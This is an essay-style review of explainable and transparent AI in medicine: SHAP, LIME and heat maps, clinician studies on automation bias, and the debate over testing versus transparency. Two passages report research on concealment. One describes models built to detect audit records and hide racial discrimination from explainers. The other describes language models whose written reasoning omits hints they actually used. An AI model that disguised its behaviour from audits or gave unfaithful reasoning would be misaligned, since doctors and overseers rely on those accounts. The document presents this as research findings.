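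Suppose a model adds 20 points for high creatinine and ignores urea, in a hospital where half the patients have high values of both and the other half have normal values of both. A patient with high values scores 10 points above average, and SHAP divides those 10 points between creatinine and urea. To do so, it treats creatinine as unknown and fills it in from other patients. If it uses only patients with the same urea, urea gets 5 of the 10 points, although the model ignores it. If it uses all patients, creatinine gets all 10. The second result describes the model better, but calculating it requires running the model on high urea with normal creatinine, a combination that no patient in this hospital has.

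Developers can also use such artificial patients to disguise a biased model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. LIME and SHAP tested the models largely on artificial records, so their explanations could hide the discrimination.

### Heat maps on images

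The simplest heat map, or saliency map, shows how sensitive a prediction is to each pixel. For each pixel, the computer works out how much the score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel were slightly brighter, then colours the image accordingly. These maps are often speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image with random noise added and averages their maps.

Testing a model with small changes to an image can be misleading. If a cloudy patch has already pushed the score close to its maximum, brightening one pixel in the patch hardly changes the score, so the patch may look unimportant. A method called integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the score's sensitivity to each pixel over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real one.

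Even an accurate map shows only where the network found something, not what it found. Rudin reprints two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a chest X-ray. A doctor who sees a highlighted area containing a cloudy patch will assume that the network used the patch, but it may have used the outline of the heart in the same area, or a texture that the scanner produced.

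### Why an explanation cannot match the whole model

Rudin argues that no after-the-fact explanation can be completely faithful to a black box. If it reproduced everything the black box calculates, it would be the same model in readable form, and the hospital would not need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%. In a hospital that makes 1,000 predictions a day, doctors would get 100 wrong explanations daily. A doctor who cannot tell which ones are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

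A hospital could partly answer this objection by measuring how well the substitute fits the model near each patient and withholding explanations that fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting an estimate of this fit. But a good fit does not prove that the substitute uses the same features as the model. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race, so a substitute based on race could match most of the predictions. The explanation for a Black man's predicted arrest would then be his race, although the model does not use race.

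The argument proves that a simple account of a complicated model leaves something out, but not that everything in it is false. Rudin herself suggests calling these methods "summaries of predictions". A summary can be true and useful, such as when it shows that a risk score rises steeply with the number of earlier hospital stays, but readers may mistake it for a complete list of what the model used.

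In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the black box better. They also point out that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, even where experts see no reason for the difference. When a system has harmed a patient, an approximate explanation may hide the cause of the mistake, especially if the system consists of several black boxes that each need their own explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* raises similar concerns about instability and low fidelity, and adds that few of these methods have enough clinical validation.

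### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

These objections matter less if explanations still expose serious faults in practice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks they had deliberately made faulty. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to all the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also trained networks on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

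They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed the network's prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. Scores above 0.75 mean that two images look very similar, and random images score close to 0.

When the hand X-ray carried the tag, the faulty network's heat maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, so a developer who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But the normal network's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though this network ignored the tag, so a developer could easily have raised a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

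Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. Some saw no explanation. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, heat maps, or the results of a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept defined with example images.

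Without an explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With heat maps or training images, it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about possible spurious cues. With TCAV, it was 3 among participants who had not been told and 2 among those who had. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only this last group rejected the faulty model. The drop from 4 to 3 suggests that explanations made the others more cautious, but a hospital would need a clearer signal. The participants were also judging dog breeds, so the study is weak evidence about how radiologists would judge X-rays.

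In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another program to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network. Given heat maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on pictures without the cue, as long as they showed the shape that had appeared with the cue in training.

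This qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' result, but it doesn't yet give hospitals a usable test. The detecting program learned from dozens of networks that Cardozo and colleagues had deliberately spoiled with the same cue. A developer who could prepare such networks would already know which cue to look for. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

### Faults that explanations did expose

Explanations have worked best when the bad signal was something a person could recognise and name. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students 10 of its predictions, including two mistakes. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the explanation method, LIME, highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned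 snow.

In another of their tests, a classifier sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57% on websites from elsewhere. LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People recruited online, without expertise in machine learning, improved the classifier's accuracy on the websites by marking such words for removal. They did this in three rounds, with new people in each. A round took each person 3.6 minutes on average, so cleaning one classifier took just under 11 minutes of work. Health records can contain similarly misleading clues. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a published case in which the patient's identification number predicted the diagnosis, and any list of reasons that included the number would have revealed the problem.

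Explanations of medical-image models have helped researchers who examined many of them and checked their suspicions in other ways. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps, among other methods, to show that covid-19 detectors relied on markers at the edges of X-rays. Achara and colleagues developed a procedure for detecting when a network relies on cues that people can't see, such as traces of a patient's sex. They train one network to recognise sex and another to recognise the disease from balanced data, then divide the heat maps into regions and rank the regions by importance across all test patients. If the ranking for the network under test is similar to the sex network's and different from the balanced network's, the network under test may be using sex as a shortcut. They report that dimming the suspect regions reduced the gap in performance between groups. The procedure requires researchers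 to suspect that sex is the shortcut and to have patients' sex on record.

### The case for explaining anyway

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms of these methods. They accept that explanations can be wrong and that users misread them, but compare this to the misuse of p-values, which has not led scientists to give up significance testing. They would train users and improve the methods rather than abandon them.

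Their most persuasive reply is that health records differ from images. They agree that a highlighted patch in an image is ambiguous, because a single pixel has no meaning and nobody knows whether the network recognised the same kidney as the doctor. But every feature in a health record already has a meaning. If an explanation attributes a high risk to body mass index and glucose, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. If it treats a laboratory result that worries her as harmless, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. Developers could also use explanations to discard implausible models before they spend money on a clinical trial.

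This reply limits the objection about images, but the explanation may still misrepresent how the black box works. A doctor who agrees that glucose matters has checked the explanation against her own beliefs, not against the black box. She may also mistake it for a statement about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume a cause where a system has found only a correlation. For instance, a SHAP value that lowers the predicted risk of an asthmatic patient with pneumonia describes the prediction, not the effect of asthma. Cinà and colleagues present arguments, not a new experiment, and recommend a simple transparent model wherever possible.

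### When a language model writes out its reasons

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. If a model writes its reasoning before the answer, that text becomes part of the input and can influence the answer. But the rest of the input also influences the answer, and the written reasoning may leave out whatever influenced it most.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by changing one detail of a case. If the answer changes and the reasons never mention that detail, they are unfaithful. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied this test to medical exam questions in *Walk the Talk?*. They used a second language model to change one piece of information in the questions at a time, and estimated how much each piece affected the answers. Then they compared the results with the tested models' stated reasons. In some cases, the explanations were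 misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models mention a hint they have used. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The questions covered many subjects, so these rates may not hold for medical cases or for newer models. But a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could act as a similar hint, and a doctor who read only the model's reasoning might mistake a diagnosis taken from the letter for an independent opinion.

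Images raise a similar problem. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues stress-tested leading models, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. The models often answered correctly even after the researchers removed the image, and some of their reasoning was convincing but flawed. If a model can reach its answer without the image, a fluent description of the image is no evidence that the model used it to reach the answer.

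A doctor can still treat the written reasons as an argument, checking each statement against the patient's record and deciding whether the conclusion follows, as she would with a colleague's notes. But if the reasons don't mention race, she can't conclude that it had no influence. To find that out, someone has to change the patient's stated race and compare the answers, as McCalla and colleagues did in their 2026 study of eating disorders.

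### Who can rely on an explanation

After-the-fact explanations suit developers best. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* notes that methods such as LIME and SHAP mainly serve a technical audience. A developer can examine thousands of explanations, test a suspicious one by changing the input, and lose only some time if an explanation is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise consider explanations more useful for studying a model's general behaviour than for judging a prediction for one patient. Researchers can also use explanations to generate hypotheses, as Delavari and colleagues did with photographs of the retina. Babic and colleagues make an exception for this use.

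For a doctor treating a single patient, an after-the-fact explanation can only partly replace transparency. If the model's features are named measurements, the explanation can prompt her to check a value that may be wrong, but it won't show exactly how correcting it would change the prediction. A heat map can help her notice that a marker outside the lungs is highlighted, but a highlighted lung should not reassure her.

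Some decisions have to be explained with the actual formula. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients who miss out are entitled to know the rule, and an approximation of it may be wrong in their case. Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy here to have a transparent model. For a network that recognises abnormal heart rhythms, they would put accuracy first and not require an explanation.

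Repairing a model is also harder with only an after-the-fact explanation. Asthma was a named feature in the pneumonia data of the 1990s, so if the researchers had had SHAP, they might well have discovered that their neural network treated asthma as protective. But SHAP would not have given them a term to delete, or a complete list of what else the network had learned.

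## Do clinicians catch a model's errors when they can see its reasoning?

A readable model protects patients only if someone notices its faults and acts on them. The doctors in Münster had four hours with all 85 plots of their model, whereas a doctor on a ward has perhaps a minute to look at one prediction for one patient. Several experiments have tested whether people in that position reject a wrong prediction when they can see reasons for it.

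### Biased models with heat maps

Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or removing enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians separately judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause.

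According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians reviewed nine cases, the first two without a model, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A standard model made the predictions in three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased made them in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with a heat map of the X-ray.

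Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of assessments. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | -11.3 (-15.5 to -7.2) | -9.1 (-13.2 to -4.9) |

A loss of 11.3 points is about one additional mistake in every nine assessments, or one in every three patients. The heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from -2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have increased the loss slightly or cut it by more than half, but they very probably did not eliminate it.

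For patients over 80, the heat maps could highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to recognise that the coloured area showed bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was relying on age.

The models in this experiment were black boxes with after-the-fact explanations, so it does not directly test transparent models. A GAM would have listed "aged 80 or over" next to the amount it added to the log odds of pneumonia, which is much easier to understand than a patch of colour on a rib. But pneumonia is more common in old age, so a clinician would expect the number to be positive. To catch the bias, she would have to know that it should be, say, 0.3 rather than 2.0.

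Heat maps add little even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so most of the research on explanations in medical imaging is weaker than this study.

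### A formula on the screen

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a fully transparent model, though not on clinicians. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the formula, which in its shortest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from whether the formula was visible.

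People who saw the short formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had a black box with eight features. Participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and set the price far too high. All groups lowered the price, but those who could see the formula lowered it less. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the smallest errors, and people who saw the formula made larger errors than those with a black box.

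The second experiment repeated this with prices closer to the American average and had the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they knew that a model existed, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less when they were not warned, but with the warning there was no significant difference between the formula and the black box.

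Doctors may behave differently. The participants were laypeople who received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50, whatever their accuracy, and a doctor who has treated hundreds of patients with pneumonia may spot an unusual one even on a crowded screen. But the experiments do show that seeing a model's formula does not always help people. In the first two, the group that saw the formula with all eight features had the worst results, and a readable clinical model may easily have more than eight. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a separate study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed users down and left them less satisfied.

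### Stored examples and brain waves

Barnett, Guo and colleagues tested a partly transparent model with clinicians in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), later published in *NEJM AI*. The model is a prototype network, which compares EEG recordings of brain activity with stored examples. Eight practitioners sorted 100 recordings into six categories: seizures, four other patterns that can be harmful, and everything else. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Everyone sorted the same recordings twice, two weeks apart, once unaided and once with a display of the model's probabilities and a similar stored recording. Half of the practitioners, chosen at random, had the model's help first.

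Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved significantly. They also took longer, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25. The network had higher AUCs than the black box from which the researchers took its starting weights, so the gain did not require a weaker model.

But the study compares the model's help with no help, so we can't tell how much the stored recordings contributed. A black box that displayed only its probabilities might have raised accuracy by the same 24 points. Barnett and colleagues also didn't plant any errors, and they chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so following the model was usually a good idea. The result is encouraging for the model as an aid to non-experts, but it provides little evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes. The study was also small, with eight participants of the 13 invited.

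An experiment outside medicine addresses that question more directly. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 50 people judged how safely a computer would drive a simulated racing car. Half of them saw example images that represented the program's reasoning, and the other half were told only that no explanation was available. In unfamiliar situations where the car failed, the people who saw the images rated its safety more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it. The apartment experiment found the opposite. The reason may be that pictures are easier to take in than coefficients, but this is a guess because the two experiments differ in so many ways.

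### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give doctors its reasons as text, but that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group had no help, and the other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

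Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. A diagnosis alone (5.0 points) or a ranked list of diagnoses (2.5 points) made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors.

In one study, seeing GPT-4's reasoning steps made little difference to how often radiologists accepted its mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists who read the steps adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a wrong diagnosis with only a few accompanying words adopted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether those words were correct. Radiologists did clearly worse with a ranked list of five diagnoses, adopting a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of the assessments where GPT-4 made one.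 All these rates depend on a handful of cases, since GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in seven when it ranked diagnoses.

GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or a list of diagnoses (65%, counting only the first), so its readers had better advice to follow. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of this higher accuracy. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though they point out that this removes the cases where help mattered most.

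### Overreliance and time pressure

People often follow a model's output when it is wrong, even if they would have been right without it. Researchers call this overreliance or automation bias, and it occurs with or without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A real product would presumably be wrong less often, and the review warns against applying these figures to practice.

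Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They then diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The difference appeared even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

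Time pressure can make overreliance worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. To describe how much people move towards advice, researchers in this field often use the weight of advice:

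weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 80% and she settles on 60%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the AI's suggestion, so the weight she gave it is 20 / 40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. A weight of about 0.5 is reasonable if the advice is honest and independent of her own estimate, though Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

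The AI improved the pathologists' estimates overall, but they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Under the time limit, this did not happen more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's estimate had more influence on the final answer. The AI gave no reasons, so the experiment is evidence about the conditions in which doctors would have to read an explanation, not about the effect of explanations. A doctor who relies on the AI's estimate because she is short of time is unlikely to stop and read a formula.

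More experienced pathologists depended less on the AI, as the experienced radiologists had. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found the reverse among ten clinicians who predicted which patients needed a hospital bed. Those with more years of experience agreed more often with an explained model. On average, the ten clinicians agreed with it 86% of the time, including when it was wrong. Ten people are too few to settle the question, and the cases the model got wrong were also the hardest to judge.

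In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors trusted an AI's wrong labels even though their patients' outcomes contradicted them. The AI classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, but these patients recovered at the same rate as the others. Doctors still gave them the treatment more often and thought it worked better for them. Most did so even when the treatment had no effect on anyone.

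Explanations can encourage overreliance because a prediction that comes with reasons looks more trustworthy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* reports a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues. Participants who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even incorrect ones. Clinical findings are more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations made them better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review also associates this study and two others with overreliance or related biases, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

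### Telling doctors where to look

The warning about bathrooms helped because it showed people which prediction to doubt. A randomised trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a similar approach with 72 doctors who had received training in AI. They worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

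The traffic light in effect gave the doctors a second opinion, and they did not need to understand how ChatGPT worked to benefit from it. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so either could account for the gain. A light like this would be least useful where all the language models make the same mistake, for instance because they learned the same bias from similar text.

### Inspection before use and at the bedside

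Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from their model's formula that it would overvalue additional bathrooms, so they designed an apartment that it would misprice. They write that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. However, seeing the formula made it harder for participants to correct the model's errors.

A development team can investigate which patients a model would get wrong, check a suspicion against thousands of records, and change the model for everyone. A doctor at the bedside sees the model applied to one patient. If a weight looks odd, she can't tell from that patient whether it is wrong, and ignoring it would protect only that patient. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, similarly distinguishes understanding a model from understanding one prediction, and reports that clinicians mainly need the latter.

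Transparency has a better record with development teams than with clinicians. By reading models, teams found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data and the change in the clotting test at Münster. But these are individual cases, and neither included a comparison between a team with a transparent model and a team with only a black box and good tests. The evidence about bedside use comes from randomised experiments, a stronger design, but most of them tested heat maps or language models, or recruited laypeople. To settle the question, researchers would have to give clinicians identical predictions from a GAM, show only half of the clinicians its terms, and plant errors in some of the predictions. So far, the claim that a visible formula helps a busy doctor catch errors has little support, and the apartment experiments are a reason to doubt it.

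Teams can also over-trust what they read. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) cites research in which data scientists misused explanation tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023), people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believed. Tools like SHAP explain black boxes, but the doctors in Münster also invented reasons for curves they did not understand. Chang and colleagues found that GAMs with few features can treat rare groups of patients unfairly, and a reviewer who reads only the remaining terms will find nothing to object to.

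It therefore helps if the reviewers include people who did not build the model. Practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) described inspection as cooperative work, in which a readable model gave data scientists and operations staff something to discuss. One of them found that other teams accepted a model's limits more easily once they trusted the model. In a hospital, these discussions could produce a list of patients for whom the model is unreliable, such as those with a blood test result outside the range in the training data. The software could then warn the doctor when she opens such a patient's record, and ask for her own estimate before it shows the model's.

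## If testing shows that a model works, must it also be transparent?

A hospital that can't count on busy doctors to catch a model's errors could rely on testing instead. If trials show that patients do better with the model, perhaps it doesn't have to be transparent. Doctors already prescribe many drugs because trials show they work, without fully understanding how.

### The case for testing alone

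The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard repeat his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before arguing against him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

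London also thinks that theories have often misled doctors where trials did not. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Doctors' own judgement is opaque too. When a doctor decides how a patient's age and other illnesses should change her treatment, colleagues can't inspect the associations he relies on, and he may not know them himself. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of past cases to see how often it is right.

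If a transparent model is less accurate, using it can harm patients. Suppose a black box finds 90% of the cancers in a screening programme and a transparent model finds 87%, with the same number of false alarms. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the transparent model misses 30 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for such losses. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to prioritise explanations over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

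The argument is weaker where choosing a transparent model sacrifices negligible accuracy, as is the case for most tables of familiar measurements. London also sets a high standard for testing. He wants developers to name the exact decision a model is for, test it on several datasets, and find the conditions under which it fails. They should then compare it with usual care in a prospective trial that measures patients' health, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. Most published models fall far short of this standard. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation, a more basic requirement, in only a quarter of the imaging studies they reviewed.

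London draws a different lesson from the asthma rule than Caruana and colleagues do. He would forbid any untested use of the model, such as deciding whom to admit, rather than repair it. But the researchers of the 1990s were planning a trial of that use. If they had not read the rule, they might have learned of the problem when asthmatic patients died in the trial.

### Trust in a reliable process

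Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain why a doctor may believe a result that nobody can trace. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that she may believe it if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They give the example of a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation, but she needs evidence that the program is reliable, which can come from four sources:

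- comparison of its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the way someone built the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures with such programs
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that transparency cannot do this. If a second program displays the inner workings of a black box as a heat map or a decision tree, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may leave out important variables. If she asks for a third program to explain the second, she has to trust that one too.

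This is a good objection to after-the-fact explanations, which are what Durán and Jongsma mean by transparency here. It doesn't apply to a points score for seizures, because the doctor adds up the points herself and no second program comes between her and the formula. Durán and Jongsma say little about models that are readable from the start, except to ask whether building them would defeat the purpose of using AI. They are also inconsistent, because they write in their abstract that reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

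They don't think reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable model finds a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both accept the prediction, and reading the model's formula would not resolve their disagreement.

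Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, acknowledge that several critics questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. A more practical difficulty is that reliabilism sets no standard for how accurate a model must be. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that its formal definition only requires a reliable model to be right more often than an unreliable one. If the old model was right half of the time, a new one that is right 55% of the time would count as reliable. A hospital needs to know how accurate the chemotherapy program must be, and on which patients, before anyone follows its dose recommendations.

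### Explanations for different purposes

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, thinks people who ask for an explanation should first say what they need it for. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) describes the three kinds of explanation he distinguishes. Engineers want to know how a model calculates its output so they can repair it. A doctor choosing a treatment may want to know what is causing the patient's risk. Anyone who uses a model needs enough information to decide whether to trust it.

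Sometimes one explanation serves all three purposes. The standard American formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke consists of multiplication and addition. Two of its inputs, cholesterol and blood pressure, are causes of heart disease, and a doctor who sees that cholesterol is high can prescribe a drug to lower it. In other cases, an explanation serves one purpose but not another. Shah describes a model of death in hospital that relied partly on whether a priest had visited the patient. Doctors might distrust it for that reason, although its predictions were accurate. Shah says that if nine of its last ten predictions of death within 24 hours were right, that is all a doctor needs to know to call the family.

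The example also shows a weakness of relying on accuracy. Staff who have sent for a priest probably already know that the patient is dying, and may have called the family. A model that bases its prediction on the call for a priest can score very well in a test without giving staff any new information. A hospital would learn of this problem before buying the model if it had the explanation that Shah considers a distraction.

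Shah concludes that in medicine "judicious testing should be enough", and he compares a prediction to a weather forecast, which people use without knowing how meteorologists made it. He makes an exception for software that automatically denies people things such as jobs, bail, loans or places in health care programs, and wants the law to require a causal explanation in those cases. The cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected patients for extra help if they scored above a certain level, so his exception would presumably cover it.

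### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote accepts that models need clinical trials but doubts that a hospital can learn as much from a trial of a model as from a trial of a drug. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's output depends on the cameras, laboratory tests and record-keeping that supply its inputs, which can differ even between two hospitals in the same city. Grote cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many photographs taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand.

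The inputs also change over time within a single hospital, as when Münster changed its clotting test in 2019. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of death, and its alarm prompts treatment that halves the risk. Next year's records will show that 20% of them died. The model will appear to have overestimated the risk, and if a developer retrains it on those records, it will underestimate the risk these patients would face without the alarm.

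Models differ from drugs only in degree. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant, and many patients who take a drug are older or sicker than those in its trials. A hospital can retest a black box every few months, so a change in the inputs doesn't prove that a model must be transparent. But transparency makes the retesting easier to direct. When the laboratory changes its clotting test, someone who can read the model knows which curves depend on that test and can remove them that day. With a black box, the hospital has to wait until enough new patients have lived or died to show whether the predictions are still right.

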